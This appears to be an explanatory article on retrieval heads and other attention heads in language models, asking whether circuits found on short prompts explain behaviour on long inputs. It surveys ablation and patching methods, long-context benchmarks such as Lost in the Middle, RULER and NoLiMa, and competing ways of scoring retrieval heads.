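# Retrieval heads in long contexts and the limits of circuits found on short prompts

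## Attention heads, circuits and prompt length

Retrieval heads are attention heads that help copy information from earlier text into a language model's output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They examined models from four families and found that roughly 5% of the attention heads in every model were retrieval heads. When these heads were disabled, the models failed to find a fact planted in a long document and wrote a fluent but wrong answer. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads did much less damage.

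Many of the best-known explanations of how language models work internally are based on prompts of one or two sentences, but people now give models whole reports and code repositories. If some attention heads matter mainly when the needed fact is tens of thousands of words back, an explanation based on a single sentence could be correct for that sentence and still leave out part of what the model does with a long input.

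### One attention head, step by step

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Dursley", which becomes "D", "urs" and "ley". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel, since any later layer can read what an earlier layer writes to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities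 for the next token.

A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, so only the attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and it adds up their results.

A head starts by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position encodes what kind of token to read from. The key at each position encodes what kind of token sits there, and the value holds the content to copy. The head then takes the dot product of the current query with every key up to that point, divides by the square root of the key length *d*, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. For a current position *i* and an earlier or equal position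 *j*, the attention weight and the head's output are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The matrix $W_O$ converts the weighted average of the values back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the values and $W_O$ determine what it writes.

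In this example, an attention head is at the third token of "Anna", "Lee", "Anna". With *d* = 4, its query is (2, 0, 2, 0) and the keys of the three tokens are (1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The dot products are 2, 6 and 0, and dividing them by √*d* gives scores of 1, 3 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 2.7, 20.1 and 1, and dividing these by their total of 23.8 gives weights of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. If the values, cut to two numbers for brevity, are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), their weighted average is (1.1, 8.4), so the head mostly moves the content of "Lee" to the second "Anna".

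The weights always sum to one, so every token in the context gets a share. Adding 1,000 filler tokens, each with a score of 0, raises the total to 1,023.8 and lowers the weight on "Lee" from 84% to about 2%, although its score is still 3. The score would have to rise to about 8.6 to bring the weight back to 84%.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

The Anna example imitates an induction head, the best understood kind of attention head. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", a model should continue with "urs", which takes two heads. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "urs" records that "D" came before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "D" produces a query that matches this record, attends to "urs" and raises the logit of "urs" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found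 induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which fits this mechanism because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. The rule is that if B followed A earlier, A predicts B now, whatever A and B mean.

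A retrieval head copies too, but what it copies depends on the question. In one test, Wu and colleagues planted a tip that visitors to San Francisco should eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When the model has written "eat a" and is about to write "sandwich", the current token is "a", which may occur hundreds of times in a long document. Matching on that token alone can't single out the right occurrence, but a retrieval head still attends to "sandwich". Researchers identify these heads in different ways. *DySCO* (2026) contrasts selecting them by copying, which the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues measures, with selecting them by how much they attend from the question to the relevant text.

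The two kinds are not clearly separate in large models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while some in middle layers matched words that rhymed, or a word with its translation. The rhyming head that they traced in detail matched more loosely than a literal induction head but copied in the same way. Another head, which earlier work had found to pick answers to multiple-choice questions, seemed on ordinary text to copy whatever content earlier layers had marked as relevant, which is close to what a retrieval head does. A third, known for measuring the width of a line of text, also linked the two halves of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. They write that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

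### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Heads seldom act alone, and researchers try to find which ones together produce a given behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads, and the edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers, performs indirect object identification, which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

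The circuit they found contains 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they reduce attention to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two induction heads also play an unusual role, in which the circuit uses their output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared.

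To check such a claim, researchers ablate (disable) components and measure what the model can no longer do. The crudest method sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output. They used mean ablation instead, replacing the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 in the intact model. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, 87% of that difference remained.

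Ablation can also understate how much a head contributes in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching, a more targeted method that uses two prompts and three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and notes the answer, "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Wang and colleagues traced most of their circuit with a refinement called path patching, which changes what one head passes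 to chosen later components while the other heads keep their original outputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching detects only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts, and that its results hold only for the kind of prompt tested. Because of the first limit, comparing two one-sentence prompts cannot reveal a head that contributes only across thousands of tokens, since that head will behave alike in both runs.

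Wang and colleagues found the GPT-2 circuit using prompts generated from 15 templates, with 14 to 20 tokens before the answer. Their separate check of the induction heads used only 100 random tokens, repeated once. They tested one variation in length by taking the output of the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer openings and patching it into the original sentences. The logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. But the distance between the two mentions of "John" stayed the same, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the relevant words are far apart.

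Changing the content had a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length alone did not cause the errors. With "Mary" repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent on the original prompts. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for instance, audits where GPT-2 small gets it wrong.

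### Position and memory

GPT-2 small adds a vector for each token's position to the token's own vector. Many newer models instead use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query and a key are multiplied in a dot product, the rotations combine so that position affects the result only through the distance between the two tokens. The pairs rotate at different speeds, from one radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian in the standard setting. The developers of Llama 3 slowed the slowest pairs further by raising the constant behind that figure from 10,000 to 500,000. RoPE does not in itself stop a head from reading far back. Su and colleagues argued that it helps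 because it makes attention fade with distance, but Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues dispute this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). They prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key draws the most attention at exactly that distance. They also show that the fading appears when queries and keys are constant vectors and disappears when they are random. In Gemma 7B, they find that heads that attend to the previous token rely on the fast pairs, while most heads rely more on the slow ones, which they suspect carry meaning.

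As *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains, a model generating text stores the rotated keys and the values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. For Llama 2 7B, Wu and colleagues put the cache at under 1 gigabyte for 2,000 tokens and over 50 gigabytes for 100,000.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that some heads reveal their role only in long contexts can mean quite different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

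1. **The heads arise only through long-context training.** A model trained on short texts would lack them and acquire them once its developers continued training on long documents. The observation to look for is a set of heads that score high on retrieval after that training and low before it. Wu and colleagues found nearly the reverse: the short-context base model already had the heads, and its longer-context descendant used the same ones. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) likewise describes long-context training as mainly amplifying heads already in place. A weaker version, on which such training adds some heads, is still open. In one set of small models in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), the average count rose from 4 to 7 with continued training, and all the original heads remained.

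2. **The heads exist in every model, but removing them matters little until the needed information is far away.** To support this, an experimenter would place the same fact and question in texts of, say, 50 to 50,000 tokens, ablate the same heads each time, and find almost no damage when the fact is near and heavy damage when it is far. The answer has to come from the text at every length. Wu and colleagues report that disabling retrieval heads hardly affected benchmark questions that a model answered directly, without written reasoning, but there the model presumably drew on knowledge stored in its weights, so the result does not bear on distance. If this reading is right, a circuit found on short prompts could account fully for the model's behaviour on those prompts and omit the retrieval heads altogether.

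3. **The heads work at every length, and what changes is how much competing text they face.** Here ablation should do harm even in a short prompt, provided that the answer has to come from the prompt. In the intact model, errors should increase with the amount of text that draws attention away from the answer, above all text that resembles it. A short-prompt circuit would then already include the retrieval heads, and what it would miss is how they fare in a crowd.

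Lengthening a prompt cannot separate the second reading from the third, because filler between the fact and the question both increases the distance and adds terms to the softmax total. Moving the fact from the end of a text to the beginning, with the length and the surrounding passages fixed, changes the distance but not the amount of competing text. Replacing neutral filler with an equal length of text that resembles the answer increases the competition while keeping the distance fixed. The most direct test is to disable the retrieval heads on a short prompt that contains the fact. The model should still answer correctly if distance makes the heads necessary, and should fail if they work at every length. A correct answer would not be conclusive, however, since backup heads of the kind found in GPT-2 small could have supplied it.

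## Tests of what models find in long inputs

### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) varied where the answer to a question appeared in prompts of fixed length and measured how often leading models of the time answered correctly. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 documents and ended with the question. One document was the paragraph with the answer, and the others were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Thirty documents came to only about 4,400 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. A reply counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

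The table shows accuracy in percent when the model is given 20 documents, by the position of the document with the answer. The last two columns show accuracy when the model is given no documents and has only the knowledge stored in its weights, and when it is given only the document with the answer.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
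| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the U-shaped curve now associated with the phrase "lost in the middle". Its accuracy fell 22 points as the answer moved from the first document to the tenth, then partly recovered at later positions. With the answer in the tenth document, it did slightly worse than with no documents. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points across positions, while LongChat's declined over most of the range and barely recovered. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the two larger models showed the U-shaped curve, but the smallest was more accurate only when the answer was near the end of the prompt.

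Distance from the question alone cannot explain the U-shaped curve, because models often use the first document best even though it is the farthest away. The order of the distractors doesn't explain it either. Liu and colleagues had listed them from most to least relevant, as a search engine would, but the curve kept its shape when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random.

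Their second experiment used prompts with no meaningful text. Each prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given identifier, the key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer input limit fell to 45.6% accuracy when the matching pair was at the worst position in the list of 300, which is about 15,000 tokens long. The same model scored 100% when the researchers put the key before the list as well as after it. These models build each token's vector from earlier tokens only, so they can mark the matching pair while processing the list only if the key comes first. Otherwise they have to search for the pair at the end. Placing the question both before and after the Wikipedia documents hardly changed the results of that test, which suggests that exact matching was not the main difficulty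 there.

### The needle test and its ceiling

Also in 2023, Gregory Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test on GitHub. His needle was the tip about San Francisco that Wu and colleagues also used, and his haystack was essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The tester inserts the needle at a chosen depth, asks the model about it, and repeats this for many depths and input lengths. The test works at any length, and a model can't easily answer from memory.

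Within a year, the needle-in-a-haystack test no longer separated good models from better ones. Song, Zheng and Luo pointed out in *Counting-Stars* (2024) that many new models scored almost perfectly. One reason is that the needle stands out. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a test based on whole novels, notes that a needle is easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to the text around it.

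A perfect score is also weak evidence that a model has attention heads that find relevant text by its meaning. In a common version of the test, the needle reads "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the question repeats most of those words. An induction head that matches several words in a row could use the repeated phrase to find the number, so a perfect score may show only that literal matching works over long distances.

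### Several needles, chains and counts

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the adjustable length of the needle test but makes the task harder. In some of its 13 tasks, the model has to retrieve one or all of several hidden needles. In variable tracking, assignments such as X1 = 12345 and X2 = X1 are scattered through filler text, and the model has to list every variable equal to 12345. In other tasks, it has to find the most frequent words in a long list, or answer an ordinary question when the paragraph containing the answer is placed among unrelated ones.

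RULER tested 17 models at six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length. The pass mark was 85.6%, the average score of the older Llama 2 7B at 4K. Ten of the 17 models passed at 32K, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at 128K, with 94.4%. Between 4K and 128K, GPT-4 fell from 96.6% to 81.2%, Llama 3.1 70B from 96.5% to 66.6%, and Qwen2 72B from 96.9% to 53.7%. Nearly all the models scored close to perfect on the plain needle-in-a-haystack test.

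Yi-34B's mistakes are more informative than the averages. When the haystack consisted entirely of other needles, its accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256K tokens, and it often returned a value located near the right one. In a word-counting task at 128K tokens, the model could still copy text from the start of the prompt, but it copied the wrong text. Over 80% of its output was a string copied from the worked example there, which never happened with short inputs.

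Models can fail chained tasks even when the input is short. *NeedleChain* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. All were nearly perfect when the prompt held separate facts. When they had to link the facts, accuracy began to drop beyond ten facts and was poor at 50, although the prompt was only about 500 tokens. A low score on a chained task at 128K could therefore reflect the chaining as much as the length. RULER partly avoids this problem because Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models handle well at 4K.

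### Evidence that shares no words with the question

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed the literal match between the question and the needle. In one item, the needle is a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki, because the wording of the question doesn't identify the right sentence.

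GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32K tokens. It was among the best models tested, and most of the others lost more than half of their short-text score by that length. Accuracy stayed high at the same lengths when the question used the needle's own words. It fell sharply only when the text was long and the question didn't use those words.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that 72.4% of the test's needle-question pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge as well as retrieval. This is a limited objection, because the same models answered most of the same questions correctly in short texts. They had the knowledge but became less able to apply it to the right sentence as the texts got longer.

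Researchers at Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in the subject, varied how closely the needle resembles the question. They asked one question about a collection of essays and one about a collection of scientific papers. For each question, they wrote eight needles that answer it. They measured resemblance with embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that similar texts get similar vectors. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths and with the needle in 11 positions.

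The better models found even the needles least similar to the question when the input was short. As the input grew, accuracy fell for all of them, and fell faster for less similar needles. The needle and question stayed the same while only the surrounding text grew, so the difficulty of the question can't be the cause.

Chroma's researchers also tested the effect of the surrounding text. They wrote four distractors for a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, including one that gave a professor's advice instead. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the haystack. The researchers had expected the opposite, because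 a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay, and they offer no explanation.

Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the fall to length itself, whereas Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, attributes most of the loss in retrieval to competing statements.

### Where things stand in late 2026

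Small open models still do badly when a question shares few words with the text that answers it. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two of them. Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7% at 4K to 17.2% at 32K, and Qwen3-4B falls from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's proposed fix, which adjusts the position encoding, raises Qwen2.5-7B to 56.5% at 4K and 29.1% at 32K. Both gains are large, but the score still falls by about half between the two lengths.

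The strongest models handle far longer inputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes results on GraphWalks, which the website Agentpedia summarises. A GraphWalks prompt is a long list of links between randomly named nodes. In one task, the model starts at a given node and follows the links outward step by step. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's listed nodes that are correct with the share of all correct nodes that it listed. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256K tokens and 79.4 at one million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. In a simpler task, where the model lists only the nodes that link directly to a given node, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at one million tokens.

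Such a model is therefore close to solving exact lookup over a million tokens, but not chains of lookups. The drop from 91.1 to 79.4 is harder to interpret because, as Chroma notes, a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a larger graph, which makes the task itself harder. The random names also make this a test of literal matching, the easy case in NoLiMa.

Scores decline more steeply on questions about whole collections of documents, though the models tested were slightly older. In *CorpusQA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 82.0 at 128K tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2. At one million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 50.7, still well ahead of the other models tested at that length. Laboratories don't always include such tests when they present a new model. The benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its latest public model, compares the model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon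 on coding, science, office work and computer use, but has no row for long inputs.

Models no longer reliably struggle with information in the middle of the input. Chroma found no notable effect of position on its needle task in 2025. Song and colleagues hid 32 sentences at equal intervals and saw only a slight advantage for those at the start and end. *HELMET* (2024) reports tests with needles at six depths in inputs of up to 128K tokens. Models generally did best when the needle was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

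But position effects return when the task gets harder. On NoLiMa questions that need one inference, such as from a museum to its city, Modarressi and colleagues found that accuracy dipped in the middle of the input. On questions that need two, such as from a museum to its city and then to the region, accuracy in long inputs fell at every position. Chroma also had models reproduce a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, and found that they placed the different word correctly most often when it came early. A theory of retrieval would be wrong if it predicted either a U-shaped accuracy curve for every model and task or no effect of position at all.

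### Locating a fact and using it

All these tests score the final answer. A model can get it wrong because no head attended to the evidence, in which case the fault lies with the retrieval heads or whatever supplies their queries. The retrieval heads may also be working normally, with later layers failing to use the evidence. Both failures can produce the same accuracy curve.

Liu and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the second failure. They replaced the closely related distractors with random Wikipedia passages, so that words shared with the question would often be enough to identify the right document. Accuracy rose, but the models still did worse when the answer was in the middle of the input. They concluded that failure to identify the relevant document could not fully explain the lower accuracy.

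Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, ran both of Liu and colleagues' tasks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma, with 100 pairs of identifiers or 30 documents. After each layer, they took the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. For each layer, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from this vector which pair or document contains the answer. They then compared the accuracy of the best layer's probe with the accuracy of the model's own answers.

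The probe did better than the model at every position. For the identifiers it was almost perfect, even on prompts where the model answered wrongly or replied that the key was not there. Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell". They also found that when the evidence was in the middle, the probe could locate it only in later layers. In prompts with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often for positions where the probe's accuracy peaked in a later layer.

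The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is real, but it overstates how often the model has the information it needs to answer. The probe picks one of 100 options, while the model has to write out a long random identifier without a single error. The comparison also uses the layer with the highest probe accuracy, and a trained probe can read information that the model's later layers never use. Lu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, where they distinguish knowing where a document is from being able to cite from it. The link between late layers and wrong answers is a correlation, and something else about the middle positions could cause both.

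Only attention moves information between tokens, so if the location of the evidence can be read from the last token's vector, some head must have carried that information there, directly or through other tokens. The head need not have carried the answer, since it could pass on the equivalent of "document 14" without any of the document's contents.

*Counting-Stars* offers behavioural evidence on the same point. It hides 32 sentences that each report how many stars a little penguin counted, and the model has to list the numbers. In a harder version, each sentence gives a wrong number first and then corrects it. On the Chinese version of the plain task, Claude 3 Opus scored at least 0.78 at every length up to 32K and 0.80 at 100K to 128K. With the corrections, it scored 0.82 up to 32K but only 0.33 at 100K to 128K. In English, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro also lost much more on the harder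 version than on the plain one as inputs grew longer. Apparently the models could still find the sentences in a long input but had trouble choosing the right number within them. However, the corrections double the numbers in the text, and each wrong number differs from the right one by only one, so stronger competition for attention could produce the same result.

Chroma asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, giving them either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version, so the models could use the facts when nothing else was present. But irrelevant text may have made it harder to find the facts or to reason about them, and this test doesn't show which.

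*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to ask for evidence as well as an answer. The model is given inputs of 10,000 to a million characters and must cite the needle that supports its answer. A correct citation with a wrong answer would be good evidence that the model located the fact but failed to use it. A wrong citation is ambiguous, because a head may have attended to the right sentence without affecting the citation the model writes.

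## Identifying retrieval heads from attention patterns

Researchers can examine a model's attention weights, rather than only its answer, to see whether it located the evidence. They run a needle test, record every head's weights and select the heads that attend to the evidence. Several groups have defined scores based on this idea, and different scores often yield different heads.

### Scoring a head by what it copies

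The original score comes from Wu and colleagues. For their needle tests, they chose needles unrelated to the haystack and checked by hand that the model couldn't answer from memory. As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if it meets two conditions:

1. The token occurs in the needle.
2. The position with the head's highest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

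If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of them that head *h* copies, the retrieval score is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h|}{|k|}.$$

Suppose the needle is "Mira hid the spare key under a blue flower pot", with each word as one token, and the model answers a question about the key by repeating the whole sentence. The table shows one invented head at each of the ten tokens.

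| Token the model writes | Position with the head's highest weight | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | "Mira" in the needle | yes |
| hid | "hid" in the needle | yes |
| the | "the" in the haystack | no |
| spare | "spare" in the needle | yes |
| key | "key" in the needle | yes |
| under | first token of the prompt | no |
| a | "blue" in the needle | no |
| blue | "blue" in the needle | yes |
| flower | "flower" in the needle | yes |
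| pot | "pot" in the needle | yes |

The head copies seven of the ten tokens and scores 0.7. It misses the other three. At "the", it attends to the same word outside the needle. At "under", it attends to the first token of the prompt, which is an attention sink, a token that attracts heavy attention in many heads regardless of content. At "a", it attends to the needle, but one word past the correct one.

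This score depends only on which token gets the most attention. A head that gives 6% of its attention to "key" in the needle, and less to every other token, gets full credit. A head that gives 40% to "key" but 45% to the attention sink gets none, although it may bring far more of the needle's content to the current position. So a low score is weak evidence that a head plays no part in retrieval.

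A high score also does not distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "Mira hid the spare", an induction head that matches the last few words will attend to "key" in the needle regardless of the question. The question is needed to locate the needle only at the start of the answer, when the model has not yet written anything for an induction head to match.

Wu and colleagues tested each model on three sets of question, needle and haystack, at 20 lengths between 1K and 50K tokens and with the needle at ten depths, for a total of 600 tests per model. They averaged each head's score over the tests and classified heads with an average above 0.1 as retrieval heads. The ranking of the heads settled after a few tests, and for Mistral 7B, using 100 needles instead of ten gave the same result.

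Heads with the same average score can behave differently. A head that copies two of ten tokens in every test scores 0.2, and so does a head that copies all ten in a fifth of the tests and none in the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore also report activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. This would be 1 for the first head and 0.2 for the second.

The average also pools all 20 lengths, so it can't show whether a head copies mainly in long texts. Even the shortest tests, at 1K tokens, were about 50 times as long as the sentences used to find the GPT-2 small circuit.

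### How many heads pass

Between 3% and 6% of the heads in each model scored above 0.1. Another 25% to 52% copied occasionally but stayed below the threshold, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 7B with further training on long texts, 12 of the 1,024 heads copied something in every test, which is an activation frequency of 1. Yi-6B-200K had 36 such heads.

The 5% figure that later papers repeat has an unclear origin. In the text of their 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues write that about 5% of heads score above 0.1, but in the caption of the score plot they put "less than 5%" above 0.5. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they changed the caption to fewer than 1% above 0.5, which agrees with the 0.1% to 0.8% in the text. But in the same caption they also put 2.6% plus 0.6% of the heads in Llama-2-7B-80K above 0.5. The 2.6% are presumably the heads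 between 0.1 and 0.5. If so, the model has about 33 retrieval heads, of which only about six copy more than half of the needle.

The share of attention heads that are retrieval heads also varies between models, rather than staying at 5%. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used the same threshold with a simpler score and found 4.1% in Llama 2 7B, 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, 7.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B. The count also depended on the lengths of the test inputs, ranging from 81 to 95 for OLMo-2. The small models in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* had about the same number of retrieval heads whether they had many narrow heads or fewer wide ones, so the share was higher in models with fewer heads in total.

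### Scoring a head by attention from the question

Copying is a narrow test of retrieval. A model that answers "yes", or puts the evidence in its own words, may copy nothing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore look at an earlier moment, when the model processes the question and has not yet begun to answer. For a question with tokens $q$ and evidence with tokens $E$, a head's score is

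$$\text{QRscore}(h)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{j\in E}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij},$$

which is its attention mass on the evidence, averaged over the tokens of the question. If a question has three tokens, and a head at those tokens gives 10%, 20% and 60% of its attention to the evidence, the head scores 0.3. The researcher then averages over many questions and keeps the top-scoring heads, which Zhang and colleagues call query-focused retrieval heads.

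The query-focused score could identify heads that the copying score misses. For the NoLiMa question about who has been to Helsinki, the copying score can detect a head that attends to "Yuki" when the model writes the name. But the model must first connect "Helsinki" in the question with the Kiasma museum in the text, and a head that attends from one to the other would have a high query-focused score even if it copied nothing. The method also needs no reference answer, only knowledge of which passage is the evidence.

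Zhang and colleagues also replaced the artificial needles with 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval test. They then ranked the passages in other histories by the attention of 16 heads and measured recall, the share of the evidence ranked near the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, recall was 85.6% with query-focused heads, 81.5% with copying heads, 73.2% with all heads and 59.8% with random ones. The gap between query-focused and copying heads was wider in Qwen2.5-7B, at 83.2% against 70.7%.

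This comparison favours the query-focused heads because the researchers had selected them for the same kind of attention that the ranking uses, on questions from the same collection. When they applied the new formula to the old needle tests, recall in Llama was 83.4%, so about half of the improvement came from the formula and half from the more realistic questions.

The chosen heads also worked on longer inputs. Heads that Zhang and colleagues identified on 32K-token inputs reached 85.2% recall on LongMemEval at 128K, compared with 85.6% for heads identified at 128K. The difference was larger on two other question sets, with ranking scores of 63.9 and 67.2 out of 100, respectively. Largely the same heads therefore seem to work from 32K to 128K tokens, though even 32K is far longer than a short prompt.

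Attention to the evidence can still mislead. Imagine a head that gives 30% of its attention to the evidence and 50% to a distractor, and another that gives them 20% and 2%. The query-focused score prefers the first head, yet only the second picks out the evidence. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, correct for this with a score that falls as attention to distractors rises:

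$$\text{contrastive score}(h)=\frac{e^{s^{+}/t}}{e^{s^{+}/t}+\sum_{i}e^{s_i^{-}/t}}.$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the head's attention mass on the evidence, averaged over the question as before, $s_i^{-}$ is the same quantity for distractor *i*, and *t* controls how sharply the score responds to differences. With *t* = 0.1, the value they used for Llama, the first head scores 0.12 and the second 0.86. They computed the score on 1,000 prompts, each with one passage that answers the question and 49 that a search model rated as similar to it.

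The correction made the most difference when the candidates were most alike. In one test, the model has to find the duplicate of a question among many near-duplicates. With Llama 3.1 8B, the eight best query-focused heads ranked the candidates worse than all the model's heads together, scoring 74.6 out of 100 against 78.7, while the eight best contrastive heads scored 82.3. If retrieval heads work at every length and do badly only when many passages compete for attention, then how much more attention a head gives the evidence than the competing passages matters more than the amount the evidence gets.

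### How far the detectors disagree

The table shows how many heads appear near the top of both lists when researchers rank the same model's heads by two different scores. The last row gives the average overlap of two random lists. The 8 and 32 in the first row are from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest are from the lists and counts that Tran and colleagues published.

| Scores | Model | Shared in top 8 | Shared in top 32 | Shared in top 64 |
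|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, query-focused | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Copying, contrastive | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Copying, contrastive | Mistral 7B | 2 | 19 | 35 |
| Query-focused, contrastive | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| Query-focused, contrastive | Mistral 7B | 2 | 25 | 48 |
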